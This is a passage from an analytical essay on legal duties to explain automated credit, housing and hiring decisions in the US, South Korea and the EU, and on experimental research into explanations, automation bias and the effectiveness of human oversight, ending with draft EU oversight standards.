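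ECOA is broader in another way, however, because Omar doesn't have to show that a program made the decision or that his lender drew strongly on a score. The duty is the same when a loan officer reads his file and refuses him.

### Two withdrawn circulars

A lender can read reason codes off a points table, but a neural network has no such table. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed such models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lenders had to give specific reasons even if their model was too complex for them to identify those reasons. An article on JD Supra pointed out that buying the model from another company was no excuse either. A lender who couldn't explain a model therefore couldn't lawfully use it to refuse people. The CJEU left that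 question open in CK's case.

A second circular, from September 2023, dealt with Regulation B's sample form, on which lenders can tick common reasons. The CFPB warned lenders not to tick the closest reason if the real one wasn't on the form. For instance, "insufficient income" would be wrong if a model rejected an applicant because of her profession. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

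The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*.

The withdrawal changed neither ECOA nor Regulation B. A lender that uses a neural network must still give Omar specific reasons, and he can still sue for damages if it doesn't. But he has lost the agency's written opinion that a model's complexity is no defence. A court could easily reach the same conclusion, since Regulation B makes no exception for complex models, but he would have to argue the point himself.

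He would also struggle to find out whether the reasons were true. A lender might use SHAP to produce reason codes for a neural network and choose the comparison group that gives the most convenient reasons. The commentary's two methods already let a lender do a milder version of this with an ordinary points table.

### California: a reviewer who takes the program outside the rules

Omar also needs somewhere to live. A property company in Sacramento uses a program that scores rental applicants from 0 to 100 for the risk that they will miss rent payments. Petra, a leasing agent, sees the score and decides whether to accept the applicant.

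California's rules on automated decision-making technology, part of the regulations under the state's consumer privacy act, cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, work and health care. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data.

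If the program decided alone, the company would have to notify Omar by the time it collected his data. The notice would describe which categories of data affect the score, how the company uses the score, what part a person plays, and what happens if he opts out. Afterwards Omar could ask what the program was for, how it processed his information, what score it gave him and how the company used that score. The company would also have to let him opt out or appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. This last duty has exceptions, including one for some programs that assess how well job applicants can perform.

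These rules don't apply if Petra is involved enough in the decision. They cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the three conditions for involvement. The reviewer must "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision", review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

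The state's privacy agency first proposed a broader definition, then simplified it in May 2025 after widespread criticism. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes the result as an exception that lets organisations avoid burdensome compliance work.

So the company complies with the law if it provides the notice, the access and the opt-out or appeal, even if Petra has no idea what the scores mean. The EU's data protection authorities apply a similar test under Article 22 of the GDPR, but California is more explicit about what the reviewer has to know.

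This gives the company a good reason to train Petra, since an afternoon's training may cost less than running an appeals process. Omar might benefit if she catches mistakes. But he loses his right under these rules to learn what result the program produced from his data, and nobody has to check that he got a better decision in return. In an investigation, the agency could read the training materials, ask Petra what a score means and look at which documents she opened before she decided.

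### Colorado's law of 2024 and its replacement

Colorado took a broader approach in May 2024, when it passed one of the first comprehensive American state laws on AI, which it has since repealed and replaced. A company that used a high-risk system to make an unfavourable decision would have had to state the principal reasons, including how and how much the system contributed and what data it used. The person affected could have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review if technically feasible. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* also describes the law's broad framework for governing such systems, which included risk management.

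Companies never had to comply with the original Colorado AI Act. The legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The new law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but a pending challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

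The new law drops much of the old framework but keeps the duties to the person affected. Suppose Omar applies for one of the property company's flats in Denver. A notice on the company's website can be enough to tell him that a program will play a part in the decision. If Petra turns him down, the company has 30 days to send him a plain description of the decision and the program's role. He can ask for the names of the program and its developer, and for the types and sources of data it used. He can correct factual errors, such as a record of an eviction that never happened, but not the score itself.

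The replacement law no longer expressly requires the principal reasons. The attorney general has to write detailed rules before the law takes effect, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would restore that requirement. As under Regulation B, a reference to internal standards wouldn't be enough, but "Your credit score and length of employment" would be. If a company inferred something from Omar's data, such as his likely future income, it would have to name the inference and the data behind it.

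Under the same draft, a company doesn't comply if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons why the program influenced the decision. This essentially extends the CFPB's withdrawn position on complex models from credit to housing, jobs and several other fields. A creditor can usually meet both laws with one letter if its federal notice also contains what Colorado requires.

### When does a score influence a decision?

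Colorado's duties apply when the score "materially influences" the decision, even if Petra is fully involved. This means that the score is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Such influence is hard to prove from outside, because only Petra knows what she would have decided without the score.

Under a revised draft from October, the score is therefore presumed to have influenced Petra if it was about Omar, she reviewed it and her decision was consistent with it. The company can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that she independently reviewed substantial information.

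Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this presumption treats correlation as causation, and that it penalises accuracy because it covers even a trained reviewer who reaches the program's conclusion on independent grounds. Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, since Clara agreed with the X-ray program only when it was right.

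But the presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence. The company has Petra's notes and the log of what she read, and Omar has neither. If the company loses the argument, it has to send him a letter and take a second look, but it doesn't owe him damages. The presumption also removes the temptation companies have in California to describe a hurried glance at a score as human involvement.

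### A reviewer who may not default to the output

If Omar asks, the company must have a person reconsider its decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the statute's unusually detailed definition of meaningful human review, the reviewer must be someone who has the authority to change the decision, is trained for the task and "does not default to the system output". She must consider relevant, available primary evidence, such as Omar's rent receipts. She must also have access to enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it.

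That last condition covers what the reviewer does as well as what she is aware of. A reviewer who always agrees with the program can still meet it, if she agrees because she has found the program right each time.

The August draft includes requirements meant to make this checkable. Where feasible, the reviewer would be someone who neither made the first decision nor works under the person who did. The company could not use automated decision-making technology in the review. It would have to record the reviewer's identity and training, when she worked on the case, what evidence she had, and what she decided and why. It would also have to give Omar reasons specific to his evidence rather than a description of the program's general logic.

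Two passages in the draft fit poorly with this. According to one, a complete reversal of the original decision indicates that the review was meaningful. By that standard, even random reversals like David's would count as meaningful review.

The other passage is an example about a shop's credit card. A reviewer checks only that the program worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the limit. She doesn't examine the evidence behind the score, although the statute tells reviewers to consider the relevant primary evidence that is available.

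Crenshaw considers the October version too prescriptive, arguing that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override. But the statute's own definition also includes conditions on evidence, information and defaulting. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be corrected, he must give the company 60 days to correct it before he sues, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. Omar can complain to the attorney general but gets no new right to sue, whereas an applicant who receives a defective ECOA notice can sue.

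### South Korea: an explanation from the supplier

South Korea's AI Basic Act puts most of its duties on companies that supply AI or products based on it. The strictest duties apply to high-impact AI, which includes systems for health care, energy, student evaluation, hiring and loan decisions. Suppliers must tell users in advance that a product relies on such AI. They must also have a way for people to supervise the system and intervene, a plan for protecting users, and records of their safety measures, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

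Cooley also describes a duty to provide a "meaningful explanation" of the AI's results, the main criteria and principles behind them, and a summary of the training data. FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?* notes that this duty applies only as far as technically possible. By contrast, the CFPB told lenders in 2022 that technical difficulty was no excuse. Under the Korean wording, a supplier whose model nobody can explain may have to explain less than one that uses a simple points table.

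It is also unclear how much of the explanation would reach a refused applicant. A draft of the implementing decree required suppliers to post the main points of their explanation methods on their websites, along with the name and contact details of the person supervising the AI, according to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. A web page can describe how a credit model works in general, but not why it gave a particular applicant a low score.

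Critics quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* object that the government treats organisations using AI in their own work as "users", who have no duties under the Act. The Act's opening principles call for meaningful explanations to affected people, as far as technically and reasonably possible. But if a bank counts as a user, the specific duties fall on the company that sold it the model, which the applicant has never dealt with. Farid had the reverse problem under Article 86, since he could ask his bank but not its supplier.

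Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* reports a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $21,000. According to the US International Trade Administration, the science ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year from the start of 2026, except for serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's critical article *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents in which the ministry aimed for an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The Act's first year will therefore provide little evidence of whether the explanations given under it are any good.

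### Reading a score and being aware of bias

California's test is whether a reviewer knows how to interpret the output. The EU's Article 14 will also require that an overseer be able to do this, but for automation bias it will require only awareness. Omar's rental application shows how much knowing how to interpret an output differs from being aware of automation bias.

Suppose the program gives Omar a score of 62. According to its instructions, this means he is riskier than 62% of past applicants. About 4% of people with that score miss a month's rent, and the company accepts anyone whose risk of this is below 10%. Petra has attended a course on automation bias, but she thinks the score means there is a 62% chance that Omar won't pay. She allows generously for error in the program and still turns him down. Her colleague Ruben has never heard of automation bias, but he knows what the score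 means and offers Omar the flat.

Petra learned in the course to be wary, but not which scores to doubt or by how much. Ruben's knowledge is specific to the program, and he can use it directly to make a decision.

A requirement to know how to interpret the output is also easier to examine than a requirement to be aware of bias. An authority could ask 20 leasing agents how many people with a score of 62 miss their rent, and mark each answer right or wrong. If it asked them whether people tend to rely too much on computers, nearly all would say yes, including those who routinely do so. The requirement to know how to interpret the output is therefore stronger in content.

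California's wording is stronger than the EU's, but it only sets a condition for exemption from the state's rules. A company that doesn't meet the condition can keep using untrained reviewers as long as it provides the notices and meets the other requirements. The EU's wording is part of a duty that providers can't avoid by sending applicants more information.

Ruben's knowledge has limits too. Suppose the program confuses Omar with an evicted tenant of the same name and gives him a score of 97, which means a 40% risk. Ruben would interpret the score correctly but reject Omar because of the program's mistake. David had the same problem with his X-rays.

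To catch the mistake, Ruben has to open the eviction record and notice that the date of birth is wrong. California's condition that he analyse other relevant information and Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence both give him a reason to open it. The company could use a log to check whether he did, and could plant a few mismatched records among his cases to test whether he notices them.

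## What experiments show about explanations and overreliance

The property company could plant records to test whether Ruben notices mistakes. Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, and they usually know the right answer in every case, which an authority often doesn't. Their results bear on two assumptions behind the rules: that people use a system better when they know more about it, and that a person who can overrule a system will catch its errors.

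### Recruiters and bankers with fair or discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested the second assumption on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the results in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much to repay after receiving a loan that tripled in value. The human resources professionals chose whom to hire for the adding task, and the bankers chose whom to lend to. The researchers paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

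About a third of the professionals chose alone, a third had advice from a fair AI, and a third had advice from a discriminatory one. The discriminatory AI favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, while the fair AI ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the discriminatory AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the AI graded each characteristic, for example two plus signs for being male.

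| | Bankers: points paid back on a loan of 100 | Recruiters: sums completed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Choosing with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Choosing with the discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Always following the fair AI | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Always following the discriminatory AI | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than random selection. The AI's advice didn't improve their results because they hardly followed it. Even when the advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The table may overstate the AI's lead, since the researchers had no separate data to test it on, but this doesn't affect the findings about the professionals' behaviour.

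The overseers followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one and rated both equally fair. Their self-reported reliance on the AI was unrelated to how often they had followed it, which is another reason not to use a questionnaire to check compliance. In a conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues diagnose algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, which makes these overseers more like Boris than Anna.

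The AI's advice still affected whom the professionals chose. On their own, they favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the discriminatory AI led male professionals to favour men. The discriminatory AI also led Ital
professionals to choose Italians less often, a bias they had not shown when choosing alone. German professionals kept favouring Germans even with the fair AI. Human overseers therefore failed to correct some of the discriminatory AI's bias, and some added their own bias when the AI was fair.

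Real recruiters have more information than these participants, who saw six characteristics of each applicant and no CV. The participants couldn't have noticed anything like Jamal's eleven years in his shop. The experiment also can't show what effect the explanations had, because everyone who got advice also got an explanation.

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants, who generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. The interviewees asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The model took account of how characteristics such as age and income fit together, but several interviewees thought that only people could do this and that the AI just added them up. Gaudeul and colleagues blame their own explanations for this misunderstanding.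 They had used LIME, which, like SHAP, gives each input a separate weight, and the neat list of grades made a complicated model look like a points table.

### When explanations make all advice more convincing

To find out what explanations add, researchers have to compare people who get them with people who get only the AI's advice. Many early studies did this with an AI that was far more accurate than the participants. In one, people working alone recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI and 75% for people with the AI's help. In such a study, anything that makes participants agree with the AI more often will raise their score, even if they can't tell good advice from bad.

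In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose tasks at which the AI was about as good as people. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and kept about 100 for each version of each task. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

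On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either. People who also saw an explanation reached 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations also made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks.

This result combines two effects that cancel out. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose a doctor uses the X-ray program that is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, she accepts 68 of its right answers and rejects 12 of its 20 wrong ones, so she gets 80 cases right. With explanations, she accepts 72 right answers but rejects only 8 wrong ones, so she again gets 80 right. She still makes 20 mistakes, but 12 of them now come from accepting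 the program's wrong answers, up from 8. That is a poor result if the law requires her to be there to catch the program's mistakes. In the chatbot experiments by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, explanations also led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong.

The exception was the book reviews, where explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews for themselves, so participants learned to be wary.

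The researchers also tried showing people the argument for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain advice less often, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their final answers weren't significantly better.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

The EDPS suggests hiding a program's score until the overseer has recorded her own view. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI advised them and identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photos. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click before they saw the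 advice.

The table shows how often participants picked out the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation immediately | Measures to make people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photos | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Photos with wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The measures reduced agreement with wrong advice from 64% to 48%. The difference was about a third as large as the typical spread of results (d = 0.36), which researchers consider a small to medium effect. But people who got no advice still did much better on the photos where the advice was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the measures must also have lowered accuracy on the photos where the advice was right. The averages imply a fall from roughly 72% to 67%. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, interpret the results the same way and add that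 participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

This trade may be worth making for Ida. If rejecting a good applicant because of a program's mistake is worse than inviting a weak one, her employer could accept the same overall accuracy if fewer of the errors came from the program. But a provider that surveys its customers will probably find that they prefer the screen that makes them think less.

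### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. They doubt that it is simply how people react to explanations. If they are right, an explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem alone.

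The experiments tested this with mazes, because a maze can be made harder without requiring special knowledge. In the first of five studies, 340 people had to say which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For half the participants, it also highlighted its path to that exit, which ran through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers (estimated difference 1.74 on the statistical model's scale, 95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). Small mazes are easy to solve without the path, but in a large maze, checking whether the path hits a wall is much less work than solving the maze.

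The second study gave another 170 people the same path in words ("left, up, right"). They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who had no explanation. Using the written directions took about as much effort as solving the maze.

A maze is a favourable case because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the AI right, whatever happened inside the model. Maya's link to the dosing guideline works similarly, since she can compare Noah's results with the rule. A SHAP list doesn't let Greta verify the answer this way, because she can check that Farid used his whole overdraft in five months, but not whether this should raise his estimated risk by four points or by one.

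### Hundreds of experiments together

These experiments used simple or simulated systems, and each covered only one or a few tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, which, like d, expresses a difference relative to the spread of results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = –0.23). The loss was slightly larger (g = –0.27) for decisions between fixed options, which include most of the decisions the AI Act concerns.

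Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both. An average across so many designs can hide that some explanations help and others harm, as the maze experiments show. Still, the result gives a company little reason to expect that adding an explanation will help by itself.

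Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = –0.54). One team used the same kind of screen and an AI with 73% accuracy for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and classifying photos of birds. The people reading hotel reviews, who were in David's position, got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. The bird experts, like Clara, got 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

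More capable AI could therefore make oversight harder, because the overseer will be the better judge on fewer tasks. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = –0.35), though only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison.

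In the new analysis, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. This is weak support for the rules. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory because those experiments may also have differed in other ways, and it only compares people using AI with people working alone. If the AI is better than the participants, an explanation that makes them accept all its answers will also produce this gain, so the result doesn't contradict Bansal and colleagues.

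Both analyses point to dividing the work as an alternative. In the older experiments, the AI and the person nearly always worked on the same decision, one after the other. In the newer ones, they did better together when each handled a different part of the task. For instance, Ida's program could check whether applicants have the required certificates and leave her to judge their experience.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice and doctors who ignore good advice

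Professional knowledge protects doctors from overreliance less than one might hope. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
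|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A real product that was wrong in 30% of cases would soon be withdrawn, so these figures are a poor guide to how often such errors happen in a hospital. They do show that expertise is not enough protection. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a larger simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice also made participants less accurate than they were without AI advice. According to the same review, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias among clinicians and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

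Overreliance persists with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced model showed automation bias in their diagnoses, tending to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

Doctors can also make too little use of an accurate model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but the difference wasn't significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. It's unclear from the scores whether the physicians who had the model rejected its suggestions or never asked it the right questions. In either case, a hospital that only warned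 its staff about automation bias would not address this problem.

### Training, warnings and experience

The AI Act relies partly on AI literacy, awareness of automation bias and training for overseers. There is little evidence that these change what people do, and most of it is indirect.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment comes closest to testing a warning. Participants warned that the discriminatory AI could lead them to discriminate followed it as often as others followed a different AI that came with a reassurance. No group used the discriminatory AI without the warning, so the warning may have had an effect that this comparison couldn't show.

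Practice may not be enough to prevent overreliance either. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The Joint Research Centre's interviewees wanted feedback on the outcomes of their decisions. This might teach them more than a description of the algorithm, but in hiring it would be slow and incomplete.

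Training in how to use a system looks more promising. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that recent work suggests stronger benefits when doctors get a language model together with AI-literacy training. The reason could be that trained doctors accept fewer wrong answers, or simply that they ask better questions. To find out which, a company would have to count how often users accept right advice and, separately, how often they accept wrong advice.

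The evidence for experience in the task itself is clearer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the odds of automation bias among senior residents were about a tenth of those among junior ones. The sample was small, but the mammogram study found an effect in the same direction. A supermarket chain may therefore gain more by giving the task to a recruiter who has hired fifty store managers and can check the score against her own opinion of Jamal than by sending a beginner on a course about bias.

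### Does oversight make bad systems acceptable?

If overseers often fail, a rule that relies on them may do more harm than no rule. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world that call for a person to oversee algorithms in government. He found that these documents assume people can oversee algorithms but rarely cite evidence for it. According to Green, most research suggests that people can't do it reliably.

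He considers the consequence worse than the failure itself. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can point to the official who has the final say, and the public stops asking whether the algorithm should be used. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Australia's Robodebt system, where staff review was often a formality, partly fits this description.

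Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize the phrase "human in the loop" in *Humanwashing*. They argue that it hides what the person actually does in the decision, and they compare it to greenwashing.

Failure in an experiment with a badly designed screen doesn't prove that people can't oversee AI. Ida may fail to oversee a hiring program because she has three minutes, sees the score first and never hears how her decisions turned out. Some people do succeed, such as the child welfare workers in the UK who, according to The Parliament Magazine, corrected wrong algorithmic advice. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, examined real lending decisions and considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude from their results that researchers need to find better ways to combine people and AI, not that combining them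 is a bad idea.

The reply is right about what the experiments prove, but it doesn't answer Green's complaint about the burden of proof. A law that lets a company use a risky system because a person oversees it assumes that this particular arrangement works. Better arrangements may exist, but that doesn't help the people affected by the current one.

Green doesn't want to abolish human oversight either. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify its use of the algorithm in writing and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. A policy brief on the draft AI Act by ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, similarly recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it where the tests show that it fails to prevent harm. Both sides could accept this, since tests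 would show which oversight works and make it harder to use ineffective oversight as an excuse.

### When explanations help, and what workplaces might change

Explanations are most likely to reduce overreliance when they let the reader check an answer faster than she could work it out. A link to a sentence in a guideline or a spot on an X-ray can do this if the reader can tell whether it is the right one. She also needs enough skill to reach her own judgement, and enough time and reason to check. A list on Ida's screen of the three facts that most affected a score might help her notice that the program misread Jamal's eleven years as eleven months, because she can look at his CV. The list would help much less if the program read the CV correctly but undervalued experience abroad, since all three facts would be true.

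None of the experiments described here studied overseers over months of ordinary work. Most participants worked for an hour or less, earned a few euros or dollars, and had nothing to fear from a wrong decision. An employee might check more carefully because she is responsible for a patient, or less carefully because she has done the same task 4,000 times. Her manager's targets could also affect her decisions more than anything on the screen, as the interviews with recruiters and bankers suggest.

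Errors are also far more common in experiments than in real use. The simulated systems were wrong in 20 to 30% of cases, partly because researchers need enough errors to study. If a hiring program makes a serious mistake in one application out of 100, a recruiter who reviews 200 will meet about two. To observe 100 such mistakes, researchers would need about 10,000 reviews and a reliable way to tell which decisions were wrong. People who notice a mistake once in every three or four cases may lose the habit of looking for mistakes when they become that rare.

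Wilson and colleagues plan to survey people in real workplaces about how often they override AI, and to observe them at work. This could show whether overseers have the time and authority that the rules assume. To find out whether an explanation improves overseers' decisions, an employer would also have to give it to some of them and not others, and know the right answer in enough cases to compare the two groups' decisions.

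## The draft EU standard on human oversight, and whether calibrated reliance can be a legal requirement

Few employers would run such an experiment unless a rule required it. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require one, but prEN 18229-3, a draft European standard on human oversight, has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias". If the final version makes providers test how people use their systems, providers will have to measure at least one side of appropriate reliance, which is whether people rely on a system too much.

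Harmonised standards translate the Act's general requirements into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request through a joint committee called JTC 21. A provider can show in some other way that it complies with the Act. But if it follows a standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The maker of Ida's hiring program could then point to the standard instead of arguing about what "effectively" means in Article 14.

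### What the draft's headings show

DIN, the German standards body, published the English text of the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It sells the document from €105.20 and shows the table of contents for free. The draft is mainly for providers and covers every sector, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, the page on the same document from BSI, the British standards body.

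Many headings in the table of contents that DIN published closely follow the wording of Article 14.

| Heading in the draft | Matching passage in Article 14 |
|---|---|
| 5.4 Specification of deployer-implemented oversight measures | Paragraph 3(b), measures for the deployer to carry out |
| 5.5.1 Awareness of automation bias | Paragraph 4(b), remaining aware of the bias |
| 5.5.2 Testing for automation bias | None |
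| 5.6.1 Output interpretation support for designated persons | Paragraph 4(c), interpreting the output correctly |
| 5.7.2 to 5.7.4 Disregard, Override, Reverse | Paragraph 4(d), the same three verbs |
| 5.7.5 Safe state transition | Paragraph 4(e), coming to a halt in a safe state |
| 5.8 RBI systems (remote biometric identification) | Paragraph 5, confirmation by two people |

The heading on testing is notable because Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier criticised the Act for requiring no more than that.

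The heading alone doesn't show who has to test whom, how many people must take part, or whether the system must reach a certain result. A quiz on the meaning of "automation bias" and an experiment with planted errors would both fit the heading, but only the experiment would show what recruiters do. The clause is also short. It begins on page 21, as do the clauses on awareness and on interpreting outputs, and the next clause begins on page 22. By comparison, the rules for biometric identification run from page 24 to 26. A short clause can still be demanding, but it has little room to explain how to design a good test.

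### The transparency draft and the other standards

A companion draft, prEN 18229-2, covers transparency. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, again mainly for providers.

In an article on this draft, VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, defines explainability as the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result", a definition it takes from an international technical report. The definition refers to the reader's understanding, so if the final standard used it as a requirement, a provider couldn't satisfy it just by adding a list of three facts to Ida's screen. The provider would also have to find out what recruiters understood from the list.

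The part numbers in older commentary can confuse readers, because by May 2026 the committee had reduced Part 1 to logging. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, used to list logging, transparency and human oversight together as Part 1, and accuracy and robustness as Part 2. The Spanish AI supervisory agency still referred to the combined Part 1 in its guideline on oversight, which it issued as interim help until the harmonised standards are ready (AESIA, 2025).

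The only finished standard for high-risk systems covers quality management. It deals more with a company's procedures than with how recruiters use a particular program. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard in July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

The others are at earlier stages. The drafts of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. An international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, also covers human oversight. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) invited comments on that draft until February 2026. ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance, and a company that followed it would not be presumed to comply with the AI Act.

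The standards bodies missed two deadlines. The second was probably August 2026, the date the Council of the EU gives. European Parliament Research gives August 2025, which is less likely because the Commission renewed its request only in June 2025.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the usual final vote on delayed AI standards if the national bodies approve the draft in the first round. Comments from that round are then held for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If this applies to the draft on oversight, the standard could be published with a flaw in its testing clause even if a psychologist had reported it by 7 October.

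### Who decides what good oversight is

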